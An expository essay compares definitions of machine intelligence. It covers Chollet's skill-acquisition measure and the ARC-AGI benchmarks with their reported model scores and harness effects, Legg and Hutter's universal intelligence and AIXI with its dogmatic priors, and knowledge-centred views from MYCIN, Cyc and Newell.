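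When P is zero, as it is for System A, the score is GD / E. A slow learner still gets a low score, so having no relevant prior does not make a system intelligent. The formula divides by zero only if P and E are both zero. This would describe a system that reached the threshold without information from any source, which it could do only by luck.

P can be zero without contradicting the result that nothing can learn without a prior, because P measures only information about a particular task. Chollet's starting state IS₀ consists of the procedure that writes skill programs, the procedure that updates the system after feedback, and the system's initial memory. The learning program therefore counts towards P whenever it contains something that would shorten the solution. A preference for short programs alone adds almost nothing to P for chess, because it doesn't help describe how to play. A network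 designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together has a P above zero for picture tasks, because that assumption is useful for them.

Chollet argues that an evaluator should control for built-in knowledge of objects or numbers, but not for built-in learning strategies, because those strategies "*are* intelligence". His formula, however, lets a strategy that contains information about the solution lower the score just as a fact would. Chollet concedes that the boundary between knowledge and strategy is partly subjective, and notes that the brain's navigation system could count as either. His measure therefore does not fully separate good learning strategies from well-chosen prior knowledge.

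### The machine with no skill yet

The formula multiplies by θ, the skill that a system reaches *after* training, and the sum covers the training it could receive. The machine in the disputed case has no skill when its engineers switch it on, but it gets a very high score even before its first chess game because it would learn a lot from a few games. Chollet's definition thus supports the learning view, although an evaluator would have to let the machine learn, or understand its design thoroughly, to find out its score.

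A harder case for Chollet arises if an evaluator scores the machine again in the evening and counts everything it learned that day as part of its starting state. Its P for chess is now close to 1 and its GD is close to 0, so it earns almost nothing for chess. Learning would have made it less intelligent. Chollet avoids this by assuming, for simplicity, that the learner returns to its built-in state before every task, and he suggests that others could extend the formula to learning over a lifetime. To score a lifelong learner, the evaluator would have to keep finding tasks that the learner hasn't mastered yet.

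Nobody can calculate these quantities, because they are built from K. P and E are differences between two values of K, so an estimate based on compression could be too high or too low. Chollet hopes for workable approximations but considers it generally impractical to count all of a system's prior knowledge. He therefore recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, where the one that needs less experience is more intelligent.

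People also choose the scope, the values and the thresholds, which Chollet regards as unavoidable. People can find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points on a page by eye, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules. An evaluator who cared mainly about longest routes would therefore rank people below that rule. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is broad but specialized, like physical fitness, which helps a person on a mountain but not on the surface of Venus. He recommends human tasks as the scope because people can judge them and care about them.

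Two people who agree about everything else can give the same system different scores if they choose different tasks. Because the formula takes an average, adding a task that a system learns slowly can lower its score, even though the system can now learn more than before. Comparisons are fair only if both systems face the same tasks and thresholds.

### Puzzles designed to keep experience small

In the same paper Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, a test that applies his ideas without calculating any of the terms. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver receives a new first grid and has three attempts to draw the second exactly. In one puzzle the rule is to pick out the shape that appears most often. In another, a diagonal line extends until it hits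 a red obstacle and bounces off.

The small number of examples in each puzzle limits experience. To equalize prior knowledge, Chollet avoided language and real-world objects and tried to require only the core knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants. He made most of the 1,000 puzzles by hand and kept 200 of them private, so that developers could not write the solutions into their programs.

Chollet listed several weaknesses of ARC. The test does not measure how difficult the generalizations are, nobody had shown that a high score predicts success at anything else, and systems might be able to solve the puzzles by shortcuts. It also puts systems with less than core knowledge at a disadvantage. The machine in the disputed case might fail in the morning because three pairs of grids are probably too few to discover what an object is and also work out the rule. So ARC cannot measure how well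 a system learns from scratch, even though that ability counts toward intelligence under Chollet's definition.

For several years, methods that had succeeded elsewhere did poorly on the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run competitions on the tests, reports that the 2020 winner solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. According to the paper, the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5 percent with test-time training, a method that adjusts a network's weights on the examples in a puzzle before answering it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's o3-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored over 75 percent that December.

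ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds each on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first set. The winning competition entry that year scored 24.03 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Larger commercial models had scored higher by the end of 2025. ARC Prize reported 37.6 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 54 percent for a system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

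The foundation believes that developers had by then given their models some of this skill through training, whether or not they meant to. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a private puzzle is no longer very new to the model. The foundation quotes the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to ARC's colours although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training, but it doesn't show how much that material raised the score. ARC Prize also reported that small networks trained only on ARC puzzles solved some of them, so knowledge of the wider world is not always necessary.

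### ARC-AGI-3 and action efficiency

In the first two tests, the solver receives all its examples at once. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. The player has to press keys or click on cells, watch what changes, work out what counts as winning, and then win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the 25 public ones.

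The foundation measures how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game, which it calls *action efficiency*. If people need h actions to complete a level and the AI system needs a, the system's score for that level is:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the human figure is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25 percent and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Squaring the ratio penalizes systems that try everything, and the limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Later levels carry more weight, and a system that does not finish a game cannot get full marks for it. The human figure comes from ten members of the public who try each game. When the foundation says people can solve all the games, it means that at least two of the ten finished each one, so a typical person might not finish them all.

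Action efficiency is closer to Chollet's formula than a count of correct answers is, because it measures how much experience a player uses. But experience is only part of the formula's denominator. The score counts every action equally, however much the action reveals, and doesn't count reasoning between actions. It also includes no estimate of what the player knew beforehand, though the foundation tries to limit prior knowledge by making the games unfamiliar.

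No model reached 1 percent when ARC-AGI-3 launched. The Decoder, in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37 percent, while the foundation's April revision of its paper put Anthropic's Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 percent. Scores rose slowly at first, then quickly. Alberto, in the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 1.5 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent on 24 July.

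On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent on the same private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores differ because the model was run with two different *harnesses*. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves, and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still use. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's own software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from move to move and condensed long histories.

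*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports still higher scores for December. It lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2 percent on the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3 percent on the Standard harness and 100 percent on the Provider Adapter. These figures are less certain than the earlier ones until ARC Prize confirms them.

### What the scores show about learning

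Astra's results are strong evidence that a trained model can learn new rules from little experience. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency even after machines could finish the games. If the private games were as new to Astra as the foundation intended, stored answers could not explain Astra's results.

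The gap between Astra's two scores shows how much this kind of learning depends on memory. Astra scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", but only 62.7 percent on the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol completed all six levels of a game once it could keep its reasoning, while no leading model had passed the first level on the official harness. If a frozen model learns only from its current input, deleting its reasoning after each move deletes much of what it has learned, so the score reflects both the model and its memory.

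This also makes some comparisons misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, though the two models had used different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent. With retained reasoning, Sol scored 38.3 percent in OpenAI's own test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In the same article, Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test.

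He has good reason to make that distinction, because engineers can also add skill through a harness. Researchers at Duke University wrote one after studying a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 stayed at 0 percent on one game but rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on another, where most of the understanding came from the researchers.

None of these scores measures priors (P), which Chollet's formula includes along with experience (E). If Astra is the learner, its trained weights are part of its starting state, and whatever they contain about grids, games and planning counts toward P. If the procedure that trained Astra is the learner, the relevant training data count toward E. Either way, the formula's denominator is much larger than the number of moves in a game, and nobody knows how large, so a model could beat every person at action efficiency and still score low on the formula.

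Some of that prior may be specific to the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out later, but the Witness result is not evidence about Astra.

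People also bring prior knowledge to these games, from whatever evolution gave them and from years of experience with objects, screens and often other games. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of experienced player, and it gives little evidence of which would learn faster from scratch. ARC Prize calls Astra progress towards generalization but denies that it has shown general intelligence. The games also differ from most things worth learning because they have fixed rules and definite endings.

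### Capacity and adaptation in other definitions

The psychologist Herbert Woodrow, another contributor to the 1921 symposium, described intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Like Chollet, he placed intelligence in the learning rather than in the resulting skill, so he too could call the machine in the disputed case intelligent in the morning. But his definition doesn't consider how efficiently the capacity is acquired. OpenAI Five meets it by having learned Dota 2, even though that took 45,000 years of play. The definition fits one feature of current models unusually well, because a network acquires a capacity to learn from its input during training.

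Woodrow later found evidence against a simple version of his idea. In *The Ability to Learn* (1946), he reported that how much people improved with practice at one task was a poor guide to how much they would improve at others, and had little to do with their intelligence-test scores. Improvement is an imperfect measure of learning capacity, because people who start well have less room to improve. Still, his finding is a reason to be cautious about any single number for learning, including Chollet's average, which could be the same for a learner that is equally good at all its tasks and one that is very good at half of them and very bad at the rest.

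The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) specifies that the system has limited computing power, has to respond in time, and must remain open to unforeseen tasks. A program that works through a fixed procedure with all the information and time it needs is not intelligent on this definition, no matter how good its answers are. The machine in the disputed case could qualify immediately if it adapted in time and with limited means, because Wang expects an intelligent system to lack some of the knowledge it needs.

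Wang's definition accounts for computing resources, which Chollet's main formula leaves out. Under that formula, a learner can spend any amount of time thinking about a few examples without penalty. Chollet mentions time, energy and computation as possible additions, and they would make a difference on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 99.9 percent on 55 private games at a cost of $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra used fewer actions than the human players but cost much more per game. Wang's definition gives no way to weigh actions against money, because it describes a kind of system and does not place systems on a scale.

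In a 2025 overview of work on general intelligence, Michael Timothy Bennett defines intelligence as adaptation and, like Wang, treats limited resources as part of the problem. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), he argues that an adaptive system should choose, among the hypotheses that fit its examples, the one that rules out the fewest other possibilities. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, this method generalized between 1.1 and 5 times as often as choosing the hypothesis with the shortest description.

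Bennett and Chollet therefore agree that the shortest rule that fits past data can predict new cases poorly, as it did for the points on a line. Bennett's proof that no other criterion is better overall assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Wolpert's critics had rejected a similar assumption about labelling rules. In a world where simple patterns are common, a learner that prefers short descriptions could still do better.

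## Intelligence as performance across all environments

Chollet's measure rewards gaining skill from little experience, while the measure in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) depends only on an agent's results, however it achieves them. Legg and Hutter looked for what ten definitions by psychologists had in common. The shared idea was roughly that an individual faces a situation it does not fully know in advance and does well or badly at some goal. They condensed this into the informal definition that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

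Knowledge is not a separate part of this definition. Legg and Hutter object to Henmon's phrase "knowledge possessed" by asking whether a library would then be intelligent. They think knowledge matters only if an agent can use it to achieve something.

### From the sentence to the formula

Legg and Hutter describe every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses each round how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the player does best to keep guessing "one". If they are biased, a good player will notice after some rounds and change the guess. Legg and Hutter use rewards instead of instructions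 because a machine, like a dog, may not understand an explanation.

The formal definition adds up an agent's results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's *universal intelligence*. The agent π is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action, after any history of actions, observations and rewards. The environment μ is a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. These weights apply the idea behind Solomonoff's prior to environments instead of sequences. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards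 never add up to more than 1.

The limit on total reward determines how much early success counts relative to later success. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 points a round. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, at 0.2 points a round, and then earns a full point every round. After 100 rounds the explorer has 36 points against about 90. After 1,000 rounds it is ahead, with 936 points against about 900. Which agent is better depends on how much the later rounds are worth, and Legg and Hutter leave that to each environment. Since the rewards can't add up to more than 1, they must eventually shrink, and how long an agent can explore and still come out ahead depends on how quickly they do.

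There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter cannot give them all equal weight. They reply to critics that Wolpert's theorem does not apply to their measure for this reason. They give simple environments more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this principle can still do badly. In another of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for a "yes" and loses it for a "no". After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player will say "yes" again, unaware that a "yes" in the thirteenth round will get the player shot. Someone not intelligent enough to see the pattern might say "no" and live. The sensible player can still rank higher under the formula, because a world where "yes" always wins the note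 has a shorter description than a world with one lethal exception, and therefore gets more weight.

### Why the measure rewards learning

People often describe universal intelligence as a measure of the ability to learn. Legg and Hutter encourage this when they discuss whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. They say the answer depends on the time scale. Solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, and solving it eventually may take only blind trial and error, so they conclude that intelligence is the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows.

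But the formula has no term for learning. V adds up rewards, and a reward counts the same whether the agent used built-in knowledge to earn it or had just learned what to do. Learning raises the score only because no fixed behaviour does well in every environment.

This is easy to check in a version with only two worlds, one where the right answer is always 0 and one where it is always 1. The agent gives an answer at each step and then sees the right one. A right answer at step t earns 2^(−t), so the first step is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and all the steps together 1. One agent, the knower, always says 0, so it earns 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. Another agent, the learner, guesses at random on the first step and then copies the answer it has seen. It has an even chance of earning the first 1/2 and always earns the remaining 1/2, so its expected total is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 in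 either world.

If the two worlds have equal weight, the learner outscores the knower by 0.75 to 0.5. If the first world has a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the knower outscores the learner by 0.9 to 0.75, without learning anything. With weights of the form 2^(−K), the second world's shortest program only has to be a little over three bits longer than the first's to produce this nine-to-one ratio.

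A system that relies on what it already knows does much worse under the full formula, because its knowledge suits only a few of the infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learning program, which records how much reward each action has brought after each observation and usually repeats the best one. Deep Blue would get a lot of reward in chess but little elsewhere, and chess has a small weight because it takes many bits to describe. The basic program would score higher because it would exploit some regularity in a huge number of environments, including very simple ones.

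The machine in the disputed case would also score high as soon as its engineers switched it on, because V includes the rewards it will earn later by using what it has learned. If the engineers disabled its learning first, it would score about as low as an agent that acts at random. These scores agree with the learning view. A defender of the knowledge view could accept the high score but say that it is only a forecast of how well the machine will perform.

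By the evening the machine has mastered chess and medicine, but its score has hardly changed. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, its weight in the score would be 2^(−1000), or about one in 10^301. Medicine would presumably weigh even less. Anyone who thinks a day of successful study makes the machine much more intelligent will find this hard to accept.

### AIXI, the highest scorer

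The measure grew out of Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, an ideal agent. AIXI starts with no experience, only a universal prior, which gives simpler environments higher probability. After each observation, it shifts probability towards the environments under which that observation was more likely. It then evaluates all the possible outcomes of every course of action and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

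AIXI gets the highest possible score almost by definition. Υ is a weighted sum of rewards, and AIXI uses the same weights as probabilities to choose the actions that maximize that sum. Other agents can still score higher in particular environments.

The same reasoning leads to a better agent for the two worlds. If the first world has a weight of 0.9, the agent should start by saying 0 and then copy the answer it sees. It earns 1 in the first world and 0.5 in the second, for a weighted score of 0.95, which is higher than either the knower's or the learner's. The knower beat the learner only because the learner ignored the weights when making its first guess.

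AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible by this measure, learns from scratch, which seems to support the learning view strongly. But it has an unusual advantage because, before it observes anything, it already gives each environment the same weight that the measure uses to score agents.

No program can carry out AIXI's calculations, but a program could come very close to AIXI's score without containing any learning procedure. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that a table could list AIXI's action for every possible history up to some step. If rewards halve at each step, as in the two worlds, the first ten steps contain 99.9 percent of the total. With two possible actions and two possible responses at each step, the table would need about 350,000 entries. Such a table must exist, although there is no general method for filling it in.

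By Choi's criterion the table only memorizes, because it has to grow with the number of cases it covers. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of consequence. In response to the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its replies in a huge table, they say they do not care how an agent works if it succeeds in a wide range of environments. For the first ten steps the table responds to experience, since its entries depend on what has happened so far. Υ does not measure "learning capacity" if the term refers to an agent's inner workings.

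### The choice of reference machine

K(μ) is the length of a program that runs on a particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the *reference machine*. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, but a constant of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. In the two worlds, a difference of just over three bits was enough for the knower to win. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

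Leike and Hutter proved that a badly chosen prior can stop AIXI from learning. For any behaviour that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing, there is a reference machine that gives a very high weight to one particular environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but if the agent ever does anything else, it goes to "hell", where it never receives reward again. They call the resulting prior *dogmatic*. An AIXI with this prior will keep doing nothing unless the reward it expects from doing nothing falls close to zero. Because it never tries anything else, it never finds out that other actions don't lead to hell, and it goes on giving that possibility the same probability as at the start.

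AIXI can then do worse than random guessing. For example, if an agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, the dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only every third bit right, while random guessing would get half of them right.

With a strong enough dogmatic prior, AIXI scores about as well as the behaviour that the prior protects. If that behaviour is bad enough, the agent scores close to the minimum when the evaluator uses an ordinary reference machine. Changing the evaluator's machine can alter scores just as drastically. With one choice, an ordinary AIXI scores almost 0 while every agent that takes a different first action scores almost 1. With another, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence".

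They also describe the machines in their proofs as unnatural, and the results do not show that an idle agent would rank above a capable one under an ordinary programming language. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One suggestion is to accept a machine only if it and a standard machine can each run the other's programs with a short translator. This still requires choosing the standard machine, and it may not keep out much bias. If an AIXI gives up its protected behaviour only when it expects less than a thousandth of the possible reward, the dogmatic machine behind it needs a translator of at most ten bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction is longer, but part of its length depends on the complexity of the protected behaviour, which is very low when that behaviour is doing nothing.

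This affects what "knowing nothing" can mean, because two AIXI agents could both start without any experience, differ only in the reference machines behind their priors, and score at opposite ends of the scale. Even if a system has learned nothing yet and will make ideal use of everything it observes, its score still depends on how well its prior matches the evaluator's weights.

A bad prior does less damage to a learner that only makes predictions. The learner sees the right answer whatever it guessed, and if some program generates the sequence, a different reference machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. An agent, however, often has to act to find things out, so a bad prior can keep it from finding the evidence that would correct the prior. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to the early steps, when the agent has little besides its prior to rely on but already needs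 to earn rewards.

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than AIXI does. Leike and Hutter discuss such an agent, whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. However, it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The standard it meets is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap with hardly any reward and then doing as well as any agent could from there.

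### Tests that can be run, and the value of speed

Since no procedure calculates K for every environment, any practical test has to approximate Υ. Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random, running the agent in each, and weighting each result by the length of the environment's program. If the evaluator instead ran the programs from shortest to longest, the agent would need a reset after each one, or it could learn the order of the test and exploit it. Legg and Veness (2011) noted in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

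An older test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, avoids the problem by using a measure of complexity that includes a program's running time as well as its length. It asks people or machines to complete sequences of letters. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of 12 because it alternates between a series that skips forwards through the alphabet and one that runs backwards (the next letter is g). The idea is still in use, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a C-test with language models as the reference. Legg and Hutter mainly object that nothing in the C-test responds to what the examinee does, whereas they think success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

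In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe set out a test that does respond, which they call an *anytime* test. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) explains that such a test should converge quickly on the examinee's level and give a better estimate the longer it runs. The test was meant to measure apes, people and machines on one practical scale.

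Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also wanted speed to affect the score. It does not affect Υ, because Legg and Hutter count steps, so an agent that takes a year over each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves instantly. Speed can matter under a time limit. Suppose, in a simplified version of the two worlds, that the agent has ten seconds and its score is the share of its answers that are right. A learner that answers once a second can expect 9.5 right answers out of 10, or 95 percent. A learner with the same method that needs five seconds for each answer can expect 1.5 out of 2, or 75 percent. The knower gets 100 percent in one world and 0 in the other at either speed. In this example speed helps only the learner, because a faster learner has time to give more answers based on what it saw after the first guess.

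Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition. They argued that making limited resources part of intelligence, as definitions like Wang's do, is either superfluous or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They do want to favor learning from few observations, which they regard as a kind of data efficiency, and Υ does this because an agent cannot recover rewards it misses in the early steps. The rat is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size, but it is less convincing about speed, since a person who needed a year to answer a simple question would hardly seem intelligent.

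### Disputes over the weights since 2025

Some recent critics accept the wide range of environments but not the way Legg and Hutter combine the results. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight. This objection is serious because, without Occam's razor, Legg and Hutter have no argument for favouring simple environments over, say, common or important ones. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that any set of weights assumes that results in different environments belong on a single scale. Every overall grade, including Chollet's average, assumes the same, so someone who thinks that skill at chess and skill at comforting the bereaved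 have no common scale will reject all such grades.

A more practical response is to replace the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each weighted for difficulty. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the energy efficiency of intelligent systems, does this. The evaluator can then calculate a score, and others can see and dispute the weights. But the score is no longer universal, and an engineer who knows the list can prepare a system for it.

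Other accounts treat reward as only one part of intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six definitions, including one based on maximizing rewards, and settles on one that combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from those predictions. Under Υ, a prediction raises an agent's score only if it leads to reward. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with an intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent that learned to predict it perfectly would score no higher there than one that did nothing. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) makes universal intelligence one facet of a broader ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones. For universal intelligence, the concept is behaviour that earns the most reward.

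Legg and Hutter now apply their own measure loosely. They co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level. The report uses the measure as theoretical background and does not take it literally. An evaluator who finds "all computable tasks" too broad may restrict the measure to tasks of current and future human interest, although a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI.

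Genewein and colleagues also clarify what the measure should apply to. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so they compare it with a language model's architecture and training procedure together, scored over a whole lifetime of learning. A trained model has already learned from its training data, so the fair comparison is with an AIXI that has received the same data. The trained model could still do better on a particular set of benchmarks because its design is more specialized, but AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually as the tasks become more varied. The machine in the disputed case would therefore be compared with AIXI in the morning, before either has received any data, while a chatbot would be compared with an AIXI that had received all of the chatbot's training data.

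## Intelligence as knowledge and its use

Legg and Hutter ask whether a library is intelligent, but this is an objection only to the view that knowledge is enough for intelligence even if nothing acts on it. The researchers who made knowledge central to intelligence had in mind programs that use what they know. Many of them adopted this view after general reasoning methods had disappointed them.

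### The knowledge principle

In 1965 Alan Robinson published resolution, a rule of inference that a computer could apply repeatedly to prove theorems in formal logic. Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, recalls that AI researchers then thought they had a general-purpose reasoning engine. Within about five years they found that it could not prove theorems people consider hard or handle other problems, such as planning a robot's actions. A program using resolution could draw endless valid conclusions from its premises, but it had little guidance about which ones were useful.

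Programs with simpler reasoning and more specialised knowledge did better. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended treatments for serious infections by applying several hundred if-then rules based on doctors' knowledge. In one trial, specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had recommended them. They approved 65 percent of MYCIN's recommendations, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for each of five Stanford faculty members. MYCIN learned nothing from its cases, so its competence came from its rules.

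Edward Feigenbaum led much of Stanford's work on such programs. With Douglas Lenat, he generalized its results into the *knowledge principle*. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) hold that a program can perform a complex task well only if it knows a great deal about the world in which it operates. They think it also needs to fall back on more general knowledge and find analogies in distant subjects when it faces unexpected situations. A program faced with an unknown disease, for example, might still use general knowledge of how infections spread.

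A defender of the learning view can accept this, because it concerns what good performance requires. The conflict comes from the further claim that a system can learn only things close to what it already knows. For example, someone who knows what bacteria and antibiotics are can learn from one sentence that a certain drug no longer works against a certain infection, but someone who has never heard of either would learn almost nothing from it. If all learning is like this, a system with no knowledge cannot start learning.

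Lenat had seen something similar in AM, a program he wrote in the 1970s to make discoveries in mathematics. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb, from which it developed the concepts of numbers and then primes. After that it found little of interest, and Lenat came to believe it needed more knowledge to go further.

Language models refute the strict claim that all learning requires prior knowledge, since their training starts from random weights. The weaker claim that fast learning requires prior knowledge has held up well, because in-context learning works only in a model that has already learned a lot. This makes the disputed case less plausible, since it involves a machine that knows nothing yet learns as fast as a well-informed student.

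### Cyc

Lenat had already begun to test the knowledge principle in 1984 with Cyc, a project to write down common sense in a form that a computer could reason with. Its staff entered statements that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, for example that people who have died stay dead. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected Cyc to eventually know enough to understand ordinary text, and then to learn most of the rest by reading.

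The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith replied to the 1991 version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He objected that they went straight from broad intuitions about knowledge to detailed plans for entering it, without a theory of what makes a stored statement mean anything. A printed encyclopedia can leave interpretation to its readers, but Cyc was supposed to understand its own contents. Smith thought meaning depends partly on a system's own activity in the world. For instance, "The shop closes in an hour" is useful only to someone who knows when the sentence was true and could still get to the shop. If Smith was right, adding more statements would not have been enough to make Cyc understand its contents.

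Cyc never learned to read well enough to replace the staff who wrote down its knowledge. Lenat worked on it until his death in 2023, by which time it held more than 20 million rules and other statements. It also had more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules, because one general procedure was too slow with so much material. By then, language models had acquired much of the same everyday knowledge by training on text. Lenat and Feigenbaum were therefore right that broad knowledge would be very useful, but wrong to expect that people would have to write so much of it down before a machine could learn the rest.

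### Newell's definition

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, also thought that intelligent systems need knowledge, but he judged their intelligence by how fully they use that knowledge. Engineers can describe the same computer in several ways, for instance as a set of circuits or as a program. Newell proposed a description more abstract than the program, the *knowledge level*, which includes only what a system knows, its goals and what it can do.

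One law, the *principle of rationality*, connects an agent's knowledge, goals and actions. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. People rely on this law all the time. If a friend knows where a restaurant is and has promised to come, you expect her to arrive, even if you know nothing about her brain.

Newell defines an agent's knowledge as whatever an observer has to attribute to it to predict its behaviour from the principle of rationality. A library has no goals and takes no actions, so it has no knowledge in this sense, however many books it holds.

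In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (1989), Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird define a system as intelligent to the degree that it behaves as its knowledge-level description predicts, which means using all its relevant knowledge to reach its goals. Newell also adopts this definition in his book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). A perfectly intelligent system would have no internal limits on memory or computing power, so any physical system with a wide range of goals and a lot of knowledge falls short.

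A puzzle that Newell mentions for another purpose shows how people can fail to use what they know. Two squares are removed from opposite corners of a chessboard, and the question is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares if each domino covers two neighbouring squares. Trying every arrangement would take far too long. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the answer is no. Most people who fail to find this argument already know every fact in it, so on Newell's definition they have enough knowledge to solve the problem but too little intelligence.

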